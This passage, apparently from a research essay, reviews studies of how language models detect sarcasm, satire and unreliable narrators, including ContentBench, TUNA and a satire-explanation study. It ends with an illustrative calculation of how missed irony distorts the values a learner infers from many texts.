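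A model can make either kind of mistake about a tweet without inverting a value, because an ironic tweet may not evaluate anything. ContentBench, presented in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026), tests value inversion more closely. Models had to sort 1,000 invented posts about academic research into genuine praise, genuine criticism, sarcastic criticism, neutral questions and statements about procedure. The sarcastic posts pretend to admire weak research. In one, the writer is "deeply impressed" by a mindfulness exercise that raised exam marks by 0.8 points out of 100. Of the 59 models Haman tested in September 2025, 48 classified this post as genuine praise, which reverses the writer's opinion of the study.

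On half the posts, which were evenly divided among the five categories, the models' average recall was 52% for sarcastic criticism and between 93% and 96% for the other categories. A quarter of the models found 14% or less of the sarcastic posts, and another quarter found more than 92%.

Haman filled the other half with sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, had misread. Several cheap models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, recognised every one. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a home computer, recognised 4%. Bollepally and colleagues asked people and models, including Llama 3.2 3B, to rate sentences on 40 scales. They then compared which sarcastic sentences were rated similarly, and found almost no correlation between the pattern in Llama's ratings and the pattern in people's.

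ContentBench leaves out most doubtful cases, which makes high scores easier to get. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and Haman kept a post only if those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label. Haman then checked all 1,000 labels by hand. A score near 100% therefore means that a cheap model agrees with expensive ones about clear sarcasm. The test does show that by late 2025 mistaking obvious mock praise for real praise was a fault of weaker models, not of language models in general.

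### From a label to a hidden meaning

*Drivel-ology* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses one set of texts for tasks of increasing difficulty. The texts are more than 1,200 short remarks, in six languages, that sound like nonsense but make a point. In one, the speaker admires Che Guevara's anti-capitalist spirit so much that he has bought all the merchandise. Taking the remark to mean its opposite would suggest that he does not admire Guevara, which misses the joke about people who express their politics by buying things.

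DeepSeek V3, the best of the older models Wang and colleagues tested, told remarks with a hidden meaning from ordinary sentences and pure nonsense with 82% accuracy. When it had to write out the hidden meaning, another model scored it 3.59 out of 5. In a multiple-choice version, models had to pick the right meaning from five options. Accuracy fell steeply for every model when the researchers added "none of the above", and the best then reached only 27%. The models had apparently been choosing the most plausible option, which is easier than knowing what a remark means.

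### Gupta, Liu and Joshi's test of satirical news

*Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026) reports the fullest recent test of the harder tasks. Four small models with downloadable weights explained 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from The Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site whose jokes depend on local politics and slang. Two much stronger OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, explained 100 of the Betoota articles. Every model could search the web up to four times before answering.

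Each model had to name the real event, person or phenomenon behind the article and then explain the satire. Gupta and colleagues compared two prompts. The baseline prompt asked for a straightforward explanation. The other drew on Wayne Booth and described a satirical news site as an unreliable narrator, a journalist who reports absurd events with a straight face. It set out four steps:

1. Decide which type of narrator the article has. The choices, which go back to William Riggan's book, were a naif who cannot see what is wrong, a clown who treats failure as normal, a picaro who finds selfishness reasonable, and a madman who cares far too much about something trivial.
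2. Describe the surface account, meaning the narrator's version of events.
3. Work out which view the implied author holds.
4. Explain how the gap between the two creates the satire.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores on the Australian articles with the narrator prompt.

| Model | Real target | Surface account | Implied author's belief | Explaining the gap |
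|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.93 | 3.37 | 2.54 | 2.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.97 | 3.94 | 3.55 | 2.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.14 | 3.80 | 3.16 | 2.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.97 | 3.88 | 3.87 | 3.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.14 | 4.96 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.54 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.00 |

The small models did worse as the questions moved from the text's surface meaning to the author's belief, and then to the gap between the two. But every model did worst at naming the target of the satire, partly because full marks required the correct people, dates and background. A model can tell from an article's tone that its author despises a politician's excuse without knowing which politician made it.

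About half the answers about the target got the lowest mark, often because a small model restated the article's inventions as fact. In one Betoota story, a woman named Bianca Sutton pauses her scrolling to declare that she will read 20 books this year. With the narrator prompt, a model correctly explained that the author doesn't expect her to change, and the judge gave this a 5. But the model also described Sutton as a real influencer with more than 38,000 followers and a job in recruitment. Another article congratulated Canada, as a struggling "minnow nation", on its first gold medal of the Winter Olympics. The model named the real skier who won but took the joke that Canada was an underdog as fact.

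These mistakes resemble those of people who believed The Onion's story about a pregnant child in Alabama. The model that believed in Sutton still identified the author's attitude correctly. Value inversion would show up mainly in the marks for the implied author's belief, and the strongest models scored almost perfectly on those. Even Llama-3.1-8B averaged 3.87, although the average doesn't distinguish marks lost for stating the opposite belief from marks lost for stating a vague one.

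Gupta and colleagues also tried to help the models by having one of them label every sentence in advance as real or exaggerated. Scores for identifying the satire's target fell in 14 of 16 comparisons, probably because the models then ignored real events mentioned in exaggerated sentences.

### What the narrator prompt contributed

The narrator prompt raised all four small models' explanation scores on both sites. On The Onion, Llama-3.1-8B went from 2.91 to 3.80. The GPT-5.6 models had almost no room to improve, since they scored at least 4.91 with the baseline prompt.

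The improvement seems to have come from asking separately for the voiced view and the endorsed view, rather than from Booth's theory. Gupta and colleagues wrote a control prompt that kept the four steps but replaced the narrator and implied author with plain questions about what the article presents and what the writer believes. This prompt also beat the baseline in all eight comparisons, and it beat the narrator prompt in seven of them.

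Asking the models to choose a type of narrator may have added little. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B labelled most of the narrators naifs, while Mistral-7B labelled most narrators in the same articles madmen. Each model's most common label was the same on both sites, so the choice depended more on the model than on the text.

The marks need caution because they all come from one AI judge, which was given the article and the answer but no verified account of the real events. Answers to the structured prompts were longer and used the vocabulary the prompt had asked for, and the judge may have given them higher marks for that. Three of the researchers checked 50 answers, all from Llama-3.1-8B, so nobody checked the near-perfect marks of the GPT-5.6 models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none, the three reached 0.78 for the target, 0.49 for the implied author's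 belief and −0.11 for the surface account. On average they marked more generously than the judge, so the small models may be somewhat better than the table suggests.

Both prompts also told the models that the article was satire. A score of 4.94 for the implied author's belief therefore shows that GPT-5.6 Sol can recover an author's view when the prompt identifies the text as satire. A model reading through an unsorted library isn't told which texts are satirical.

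Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, applied the same idea of separate steps to detection. One copy of a language model rates how favourable the words are, from −1 to 1. Others imagine a situation in which somebody might say them and estimate how people would normally feel about it. The basic definition is:

sarcasm(*u*) = 1 if sgn(M(*u*)) ≠ sgn(E(C(*u*)))

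Here M is the literal rating of the text *u*, C is the imagined situation, E is the normal feeling about that situation, and sgn gives the sign of a number, treating values within 0.05 of zero as neutral. If someone praises a two-hour delay, the words are positive and the normal feeling is negative, so the signs differ.

A sincere person with unusual opinions would produce the same mismatch. This rule alone would classify Tolstoy's case against marriage in *The Kreutzer Sonata* as sarcasm. Inoshita and Mizuno therefore add a separate estimate of whether the speaker intends to be sarcastic, and use a simple statistical formula to weigh the two. The combined system beat earlier methods on standard tests, and needed both parts to do so. Like a human reader, it still depends on prior assumptions about how people normally feel.

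### Single sentences without names

Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, gave models far less information. They started with about 13,900 individually labelled sentences from satirical and ordinary Romanian news, in which tags such as "person" or "organisation" replaced names. People had done the labelling. The researchers then mixed in English, German, French or Italian, as many Romanians abroad do when they speak. Their four methods ranged from translating random words to having a language model rewrite the sentence, and produced more than 600,000 variants.

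They also made a smaller set for people to check. It began with 50 sentences and their variants, and the checkers kept 391 of these. The table gives macro-F1 for some of the models. Unless noted otherwise, the models had no special training for the task.

| Model | Plain Romanian | Mixed languages | Mixed, checked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.9% | 37.0% | 36.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2% | 68.1% | 61.8% |
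| Gemma 4 31B, trained on the task | 78.3% | 77.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3% | 69.5% | 59.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.1% | 67.0% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5 | not tested | not tested | 61.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | not tested | 58.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | not tested | not tested | 59.1% |

Random guessing would score about 50% on an evenly divided set, so these results are weak for models that can explain a whole satirical article. Older open models scored between 37% and 55% on the mixed sentences. Many of their errors came from labelling factual sentences as satire. Gemma 3 27B did this with 76% of the factual Romanian sentences, and with 98% after the researchers replaced some of the Romanian words with random foreign ones. GPT-5 mini mislabelled 26% to 30% of factual sentences, regardless of how the researchers mixed them.

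The mixture of languages explains only a little of the difficulty for strong models. GPT-5 mini scored only 71.3% on plain Romanian, and adding the foreign words lowered its score by 1.8 points. The lack of context is a more likely cause. Satirists imitate ordinary news, so much of a satirical article is made up of sentences that would be unremarkable in a real one. Such a sentence is about equally probable in satire and in real news, so under the Bayesian model of irony it should hardly change a reader's belief about which one they are reading.

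Removing names takes away more of the evidence. The Onion's remark about a "devastatingly handsome, round face" is a joke because it describes Kim Jong Un. If a tag replaced his name, the remark could pass for part of a clumsy celebrity profile. Several of Booth's clues also need more than one sentence. A speaker cannot easily contradict himself within a single line, and a reader who sees only that line cannot tell whether the style suits the article's subject.

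This explanation is plausible but untested, because the main comparisons do not restore the names or the surrounding paragraphs. The improvement after training shows that single sentences contain more usable evidence than untrained models detect. Smădu and colleagues suspect that scores were lower on the checked set because the stronger models had been reacting to patterns left by the artificial mixing. But the set has no more than 50 original sentences, so a few hard ones could also have lowered the scores.

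The results of the two October studies are compatible because the tasks differed. GPT-5.6 Sol was given a whole article in English, with names, that was identified as satire, while GPT-6 Astra had to classify one anonymous sentence in two languages as satire or not. Both studies took their frontier models from OpenAI, so neither shows how the strongest models from other companies would do.

### Shortcuts that raise scores

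A program can score well on a satire test without detecting satire. Researchers usually label articles by where they appeared, so everything from The Onion counts as satire. A program can then learn to recognise The Onion's house style, such as its typical phrases or dateline format.

Stöckl's satire classifier reached an F1 of 97% on a random selection of articles. Stöckl had deleted publishers' marks and authors' names, yet a similar classifier still identified an article's publisher 98% of the time. When Stöckl retrained the satire classifier without one newspaper and one satirical site, then tested it on those two, the F1 fell to 76%. Accuracy was still 88%, but labelling every article as ordinary would have given 75%.

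McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*, tried to make a program unlearn the publishers. They collected almost 330,000 German articles from four newspapers and eleven satirical sources. Their program turns each article into a set of numerical features, which it passes to two classifiers. One decides whether the article is satire, and the other guesses the publication. Training adjusts the features to help the satire classifier and hinder the publication classifier:

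θ ← θ − η(∂J_s/∂θ − λ ∂J_p/∂θ)

In this formula, θ stands for the settings that produce the features, J_s for the error in detecting satire, J_p for the error in guessing the publication, and η for the step size. The minus sign before λ reverses the usual update for J_p, so training discourages features that are useful only for identifying the publication, and λ sets how strongly it does so.

With λ at 0.2, the F1 for naming the publication fell from 49% to about 40%, close to the 38% that comes from always guessing the most common newspaper. The F1 for satire hardly changed, from 66.5% to 66.0%. The two versions also gave weight to different words. In one article from the satirical site Der Postillon, the ordinary version concentrated on "dpo", the site's parody of the German news agency dpa, while the new version ignored it and concentrated on the phrase "series of murders". With λ at 0.7,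 the F1 for satire dropped to 57%, which suggests that some features are useful for both tasks. McHardy and colleagues tested only on publications that also appeared in the training data, so they did not show that the new version would do better than the ordinary one on an unfamiliar site.

Today's language models can take another shortcut by reproducing a memorised answer. A model trained on many study guides to *A Modest Proposal* can label it satire without using any evidence in the text, so its success is weak evidence of how well it would interpret an obscure pamphlet. The same problem arises when public test sets enter the training data, a risk that Haman notes. The invented posts in ContentBench were new to the models when they were tested, but the posts are now on a public website.

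Familiarity may have affected Gupta and colleagues' results as well. All four small models identified the type of narrator more accurately for The Onion than for Betoota, and the researchers think this may be because the models had seen more American satire. The GPT-5.6 models mostly answered without searching the web, so they must have relied on the articles and on what they had learned in training. Their training could have covered the news events, which would be a legitimate advantage, or commentary on the articles themselves, which would be an unfair one. Smădu and colleagues kept the names out of their sentences partly to stop models from learning that certain people usually appear in satire. Whether to include names is a difficult choice for test designers, because leaving them out prevents this shortcut but also removes a clue that any human reader would use.

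### Disagreement among human readers

A test also needs a correct answer, and people often disagree about irony. For *EPIC* (2023), Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues collected 3,000 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit, each a post and a reply. They paid people in or from Ireland, Britain, the United States, India and Australia to say whether the reply was ironic, and kept the answers of 74. About five people judged each exchange.

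At least one reader disagreed with the others on 67% of the exchanges. Among exchanges with more than four readers, almost a third had at least two readers on each side. By majority vote, 649 replies were ironic, 2,118 were not, and 233 were tied.

Some of the disagreement is probably carelessness, since people could fail almost half of the attention checks and stay in the study. But disagreement also varied with the topic and the reader. People disagreed more about replies on work and science than about replies on health or the arts. Readers who described themselves as Asian agreed with the majority less often than those who described themselves as white, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. The gap between Indian and Irish readers was slightly larger but less certain. A test that treats the majority's answer as correct may therefore count a minority's ordinary reading as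 an error.

*MultiPICo* extends the same method to nine languages and finds that groups of readers can differ significantly. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition for AI researchers, the organisers supplied each reader's answer as well as the majority answer. A program can then learn how likely people are to find a remark ironic, which is more useful than a forced yes or no when two readers in five disagree.

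A tweet can have a correct interpretation even when readers disagree about it, because its writer usually knew whether it was a joke. But nobody asked the writers, so the labels record how strangers interpreted the tweets. ContentBench largely avoids this problem by discarding posts on which its three judges disagreed. This is partly why models score much higher on it than on tweets, and why those scores are a poor estimate of how a model would handle everything people write.

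### Whether models misread one political side more

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a language model's mistakes about satire depend on the politics of the text. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) reports a related experiment on misinformation, using an early language model called RoBERTa. Versions given extra training on left-leaning news or Reddit posts were strict about misinformation from right-leaning media but missed more from left-leaning outlets. Versions trained on right-leaning text did the opposite. A model's reading of satire might vary with its training in the same way, but detecting a falsehood is a different task from working out whom a joke is about.

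*A Multi-Modal Method for Satire Detection using Textual and Visual Cues* (2020) gives one example of conservative satire, a Babylon Bee article that a program classified as real news after analysing headlines and pictures together. The researchers thought the program lacked the political information needed to detect the oddity of connecting Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, with the "alt-right". This single example is not enough to show that the program misclassified conservative satire more often than liberal satire.

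Gupta and colleagues recommend testing models on The Babylon Bee as well as The Onion, although they want to separate a country's humour from one newspaper's style. Testing the political question would also require the models to say whom each article mocks.

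## Tests of whether language models recognise unreliable narrators

The clues in a satirical news article usually fit on one page, but a novel's narrator can be wrong for hundreds of pages without joking. Researchers have tested language models much less on unreliable narrators than on satire. Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, knew of no earlier attempt to detect such narrators automatically, so they built a collection of examples, TUNA (Texts with Unreliable Narrators).

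TUNA contains 817 short first-person texts. Of these, 499 are extracts from fiction on Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly old books. The rest are 106 blog posts, 112 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 100 hotel reviews. The fiction extracts average 194 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest text in the dataset has 1,050.

Ten annotators who had or were studying for degrees in English literature labelled the texts, and at least two of them labelled each text. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.71 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When two annotators disagreed, they discussed the text until they agreed on a label or a third person decided.

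### The three labels

The labels come from the literary scholar Per Krogh Hansen. Hansen (2007), in *Reconsidering the unreliable narrator*, divided the ways a text can make its narrator unreliable into four categories. Brei and colleagues used three of them and labelled every text for each one separately:

- *Intranarrational* unreliability appears in the narrator's own words. In TUNA this means verbal signs of doubt or bias, such as hedging, digressions, a defensive tone or an admission of poor memory. In one extract, a traveller who has lost a trunk shouts at a man on the wharf, then breaks off to ask him where he learned his French.
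- *Internarrational* unreliability appears when another point of view casts doubt on the narrator. Another character may contradict him, as when a man about to accept a wonderful offer overhears a judge calling the firm scammers. The other point of view can also be the narrator's own past, if he describes an unreliable earlier self and shows no sign of having changed. One invented example is a man who says he used to be crazy and adds that those were good times.
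- *Intertextual* unreliability means that the narrator fits a stock type. The types are William Riggan's naïf, madman, pícaro and clown, which Gupta and colleagues later used in their satire prompt. TUNA's examples include Moll Flanders, Daniel Defoe's thief, who boasts of always escaping arrest and counts as a pícaro.

The annotators found verbal signs in 60% of the texts, a contradiction or an unreformed earlier self in 26%, and a stock type in 56%.

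### How the models scored

Brei and colleagues tested six language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. The table shows macro-F1 scores averaged over the four kinds of text. The figures for random guessing are rough estimates based on the number of texts with each label.

| What the model had to identify | Possible answers | Random guessing | Models with only the definitions | Best score by any method |
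|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal signs of doubt | 2 | 47% | 42% to 60% | 64% |
| Contradiction or an unreformed earlier self | 3 | 26% | 19% to 32% | 36% |
| Stock type | 5 | 18% | 17% to 29% | 31% |

Some of the models did no better than guessing. They marked hedging and defensiveness where the annotators found none, and they often chose "madman" when a narrator described an emotion. They also predicted contradictions that did not occur, assuming that some other character would probably disagree.

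Adding worked examples to the prompt had mixed effects. On verbal signs, one example of each label raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B, the largest open model in the test, from 54% to 64%, but lowered Phi-3 medium's from 60% to 45%. Three examples of each label were not reliably better than one.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on labelled texts, mostly helped the smaller models. The researchers fine-tuned only on fiction, to test whether what the models learned would carry over to ordinary writing. Phi-3 medium rose from 25% to 36% on contradictions, but fell from 60% to 52% on verbal signs. Mistral 7B rose from 20% to 24% on stock types, and to 30% when it trained on the clearer cases before the ambiguous ones. The same training lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on stock types from 29% to 21%.

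All six models are now old, so these scores are a starting point. Nobody seems to have published a current model's scores on TUNA. The nearest newer result is for satirical news. Gupta and colleagues' GPT-5.6 models chose a stock type for each article, and an AI judge accepted the choice for at least 95% of articles. That result is not comparable with TUNA scores, because no human had labelled the right type for those articles.

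### Why a high score would not be enough

Even a perfect score on TUNA would not prove that a model can tell which values a book endorses. Booth called a narrator unreliable for departing from the norms of the work, but TUNA's labels mostly record whether an account sounds doubtful, emotional or odd.

TUNA labels some narrators unreliable even though a program could take them at their word about what they value without making any serious mistake. In one blog post, the writer's 95-year-old grandfather is dying, the family has decided to withdraw life support, and the writer wonders how their grandmother can say goodbye after more than fifty years together. The post's correct label is "madman", because the feelings are strong. A hotel guest who complains of weak coffee and a hard mattress is labelled "contradicted" because a friend had recommended the hotel. Another guest, who complains that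 the "free breakfast" was coffee and a biscuit or two, is labelled a "pícaro" because an annotator thought the wording was trying to be clever.

Hedging is an especially poor guide to an author's values. The speaker of *A Modest Proposal* introduces the problem of Ireland's destitute children with the words "I think it is agreed by all parties", and Swift also thought the problem was serious. A program that treated hedged statements as unreliable would therefore discount a view that Swift held.

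A narrator with terrible values may be sure of himself, like the boy who throws babies into a river in Bierce's "Oil of Dog". He might still count as a naïf, which TUNA defines as someone blind to wrongs, but a model could apply that label only if it had already learned that killing babies is wrong.

TUNA's example of a naïf is Huck Finn, just after he has saved Jim with the lie about smallpox. Huck feels "bad and low" because he thinks he has done wrong. "Naïf" is a reasonable label, but it does not specify which of his opinions the novel rejects. The annotator mentions "a lamentable social condition" and adds that Huck seems to have made a mistake, but does not say what the condition or the mistake is. A model could therefore label the passage correctly and still record that Huck should have handed Jim over.

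Brei and colleagues left out Hansen's remaining category, *extratextual* unreliability, which depends on knowledge the reader brings to the text. The omission made consistent labelling easier, and they told their annotators to use only what was in each passage. But extratextual unreliability fits Huck best, since the reader has to bring the belief that slavery is wrong. In the handbook entry *Unreliability*, Shen argues that readers recognise a naïf or a madman mainly by noticing what is strange in the narrator's language, which also requires knowledge of the world. If so, TUNA's stock types depend on outside knowledge too, though nobody measured how much.

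The short extracts also make Booth's standard hard to apply, because it judges a narrator against the whole work, and two hundred words of a novel rarely show what the novel's values are. Blog posts and hotel reviews are complete, but their writers normally speak for themselves, so there is no separate author whose values could differ from the narrator's. TUNA is better suited to its stated purpose of helping people judge whether everyday accounts sound trustworthy.

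### Noticing that a story contradicts itself

A contradiction is often the first sign that a narrator is unreliable. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, December 2025) tested whether language models notice contradictions. It used 25 pairs of short stories, 18 of them from a psychology experiment on human readers. The stories in each pair differed in only one passage, which made a later sentence either fit or clash. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger, but in the incoherent version she has already been described as a vegetarian.

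The researchers first looked for signs of the contradiction inside six open models. All six gave the critical sentence a lower probability in the incoherent version. The researchers also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity at the end of that sentence. The probe identified which version the model had read 80% to 96% of the time. By the end of the story, its accuracy had fallen to between 60% and 82%.

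They then asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 versions of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B distinguished the stories best, with an average rating of 6.47 for coherent stories and 4.61 for incoherent ones. Qwen2.5 7B's averages were 6.63 and 6.61. Asking for a plain "true" or "false" did not help. Two models that reason in writing before they answer did not solve the problem either, and their answers sometimes included contradictions that were not in the story. For example, one answer described it as odd that a man who went for walks also did other exercise.

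The models' internal activity therefore contained information that their answers mostly did not reflect. However, the comparison favours the probe, because the researchers trained it on labelled stories and applied it to the relevant part of each one, while the models had to find the clash themselves. De Langis and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may have detected surprise instead of incoherence. Coherent stories often contain surprising events too.

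The models' internal signals were stronger when an event clashed with its setting, such as a man dressing in faded jeans for a formal restaurant, than when a character acted against an established trait. Human readers in the original experiment spent about the same time on the critical sentence in both cases. The researchers suspect that the models rely more on general knowledge of the world than on what they have read about a particular character. That would make it harder for them to recognise an unreliable narrator like Stevens in *The Remains of the Day*, whose claims to be composed conflict with what other people see in his face.

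A reader who notices a clash must also decide whether the author slipped or the narrator is hiding something. Mary's cheeseburger is a flaw in the story, whereas Lord Darlington's question about tears is evidence about Stevens. The experiment did not ask the models to make this distinction. It also used small or medium-sized models that are no longer current, and stories of a few paragraphs.

### Whole stories

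The best evidence on complete stories comes from an older study, *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Nine writers supplied 25 short stories that they had never put online, so the models tested could not have read the stories or any commentary on them. Three models summarised the stories, and the writers rated the summaries of their own work from 1 to 4 on coverage, faithfulness, coherence and analysis. The writers confirmed that ten of the stories had unreliable narrators.

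| Model | Average rating, reliable narrator | Average rating, unreliable narrator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.45 | 3.28 |
| Claude 2.1 | 3.29 | 2.89 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.60 | 2.45 |

All three models did worse on stories with unreliable narrators, but the differences are small, and with so few stories they could easily have other causes. The ratings also depend on things other than understanding the narrator, such as how readable the summary is.

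A more informative error involves a narrator who calls himself practical and says he wants a small, normal life. He then meets a woman who he thinks is "just like me", and adds that she loves travelling. GPT-4 wrote that the two shared a desire for a simple life. It had accepted both his description of himself and his claim that she resembled him, although her love of travelling counted against that claim. One of the writers commented on a summary that "the narrator is not really to be trusted" and that the model had partly missed this.

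*Can AI Understand Literature?* (Young, March 2026), an article for Columbia University's engineering school, presents these results as limitations of current models, although all three models tested date from 2023. Newer models may do much better, but a new test is needed to find out.

Several recent projects come close to testing whether language models recognise unreliable narrators. Pichler and Pagel (2026), in *Evaluating Humanities Theory Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, two complete German short stories and asked whether various statements were true in them. One of their rules, adapted from the philosopher David Lewis, was that whatever a story explicitly narrates is true in its world. That rule can fail when the narrator is unreliable, and they did not ask the models whether the narrators could be trusted.

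*FocalLens* (2026) had models identify whose perspective shapes each of 300 paragraphs from four works, including Charlotte Perkins Gilman's "The Yellow Wallpaper". Perspective here includes a character's ideology, so models must attribute values to somebody, but they can do this without deciding whether the work endorses those values.

Surveys suggest that this gap is general. Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025), in *NarraBench*, listed fifty tasks involved in understanding narratives and reviewed 78 existing tests. They estimated that those tests covered only 27% of the tasks well, and found hardly any tests of perspective. Their list includes a story's moral, its point of view and its author's intent, but not the reliability of its narrator. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, used TUNA as their example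 of research on narrator reliability.

### The missing test

No published test seems to measure whether a current model can read a whole novel and separate the narrator's values from the book's. Such a test would need books the model had never read about, with a statement from each author of the values they meant it to support. To prevent a model from scoring well by distrusting every narrator, the test should include some reliable narrators and some who sincerely express unpopular views that their authors share, as Pozdnyshev probably does in *The Kreutzer Sonata*.

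The prompt should not reveal which narrators are unreliable. After each chapter, the model would state what the narrator values and what the book seems to support, and cite passages as evidence. Readers of *The Remains of the Day* tend to trust Stevens less as the evidence builds up, and asking repeatedly would show whether a model does the same. The answers should allow for partial agreement, since the novel neither accepts nor simply rejects Stevens's idea of dignity. The scoring should count value inversions separately from vague or incomplete answers, and human readers should take the same test.

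Researchers could also use de Langis and colleagues' paired design by preparing a second version of each book with the main clues removed. A model that gave the same answer for both versions would probably be relying on something other than those clues, such as a tendency to label narrators unreliable when they sound old-fashioned.

The main obstacle is finding the books. Subbiah and colleagues report that writers have a limited number of good, finished and unpublished stories, that few are willing to give them to a company's AI model, and that paying them is expensive. Finished novels would presumably be even harder to obtain.

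## What missed irony does to values learned from many texts

A learner that combines thousands of texts can read most of them correctly and still be badly wrong about a particular value. Take all the passages in a collection that voice one view, for instance that the poor have only themselves to blame, and treat each passage as either sincere or ironic. The result depends on three shares:

- *s* is the share of the passages that are ironic.
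- *r* is the share of the ironic passages that the learner recognises as ironic.
- *f* is the share of the sincere passages that the learner wrongly takes for irony.

The learner counts a passage as an endorsement unless it thinks the passage is ironic. Its total therefore contains the sincere passages it reads correctly and the ironic ones it misses:

estimated endorsement = (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*) + *s*(1 − *r*)

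True endorsement is 1 − *s*. The table compares the two for a learner that catches 60% of the irony and flags 5% of the sincere passages as ironic. These rates are illustrative, since tested models have caught anywhere from a few per cent of ironic texts to all of them.

| Ironic share (*s*) | True endorsement | Estimate with *r* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.05 | Estimate by a literal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
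| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.785 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.675 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.455 | 1 |

A literal reader never flags a passage as ironic, so its estimate of support is always 1, and it cannot distinguish a view that everybody holds from one that everybody mocks. The more careful learner does fairly well when 30% of the passages are ironic, but when 90% are, its estimate is more than four times the true support.

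Missed irony raises the estimate, and imagined irony lowers it. The two errors cancel only when *s* equals *f* / (1 − *r* + *f*), which is about 11% here. The learner underestimates support for the view when *s* is below that share and overestimates it when *s* is above. Collecting more text reduces random error but not this bias, so the last estimate in the table would still be 0.455 with a million passages.

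### When satire clusters on particular views

Suppose a collection covers 20 views, with equally many passages on each. Every passage on 19 of the views is sincere, but 90% of the passages on the other view are ironic. Only 4.5% of the whole collection is ironic, and the same learner labels about 93% of the passages correctly. Its average estimate of endorsement across the 20 views is 0.925, close to the true average of 0.955. But it estimates endorsement of the mocked view at 0.455, when the true figure is 0.10. This error doesn't show in the average because small underestimates on the other 19 views more than offset it.

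Satire probably does cluster in this way, because satirists choose views they find absurd or disgraceful. Hardly anybody seriously recommends that the rich eat poor children, so nearly every text that proposes it is satire. Even if satire is as rare in print as Riedl thought antiheroes were in fiction, it could still make up most of the writing in favour of a particular view.

If *r* and *f* are the same for every view, the learner still ranks the views correctly, but it understates the differences between them by 45%. Someone who knew both rates could calculate the true figure, as epidemiologists do when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

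The correction fails when some satire is harder to detect than the rest. Suppose 70% of the passages on a view are ironic, but so deadpan that the learner catches only 20% of the irony. Its estimate for that view is then 0.845, higher than the 0.785 in the table for a view that authors mock less than half as often.

### A detector with opinions of its own

A detector that treats surprising opinions as jokes adds a further bias, because its error rates then depend on what it already believes. Imagine one that finds view A absurd and view B sensible:

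| | Ironic share | Irony caught | Sincere passages flagged | True endorsement | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View A | 10% | 90% | 30% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| View B | 50% | 30% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.845 |

The writers in this collection support A much more than B, but the detector records the reverse. Its record reflects its own beliefs more than theirs, as the Bayesian model of a single text would predict. Retraining the detector on that record could reinforce the mistake.

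A detector like this would be least useful for finding where a culture's values differ from the ones the detector started with.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula covers only passages that voice a view, so it exaggerates the danger when other texts openly oppose that view. Suppose 100 passages voice a view, 90 of them ironically, and another 1,000 argue against it. A literal reader would put support at about 9% when it is really about 1%. That error is large, but the view still looks unpopular. Opposing texts give the least protection when a view is so obviously wrong that nobody bothers to argue against it.

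Even perfect detection of irony would not show a learner what an author favours in place of the view being rejected. Flagging every ironic sentence in *A Modest Proposal*, for example, would show that Swift did not want anyone to eat children, but not that he wanted to tax absentee landlords.

The model also treats each passage as wholly sincere or wholly ironic, but Swift's description of begging mothers and Stevens's idea of dignity fit neither category. It gives a novel and a one-line joke the same weight if each counts as one passage. And it assumes the learner keeps a tally, which language models do not do.

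### Reading a text and training on it

When a user pastes *A Modest Proposal* into a prompt and asks a model what Swift thought, the user can also ask who is speaking, object to a bad answer, or supply Swift's letter to Pope. The conversation doesn't change the model's parameters.

Training changes the model itself. In next-word training, the model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's settings to reduce the loss:

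loss = −Σ log P(next word | preceding words)

At the sentence where Swift's speaker calls a one-year-old child delicious, the adjustment makes "delicious" more probable after the preceding words. The formula has no term for who is speaking or whether the author agrees, and no separate step assigns the sentence to a speaker.

Training on Swift's *A Modest Proposal* does not necessarily make a model approve of eating children. A model predicts text better if it expects proposals to eat children only after signs of Swift's pamphlet, rather than everywhere, so training gives it some incentive to keep track of who is speaking. But it has that incentive only where tracking the speaker improves prediction, and it can predict a speaker's next word without representing whether the author agrees with him.

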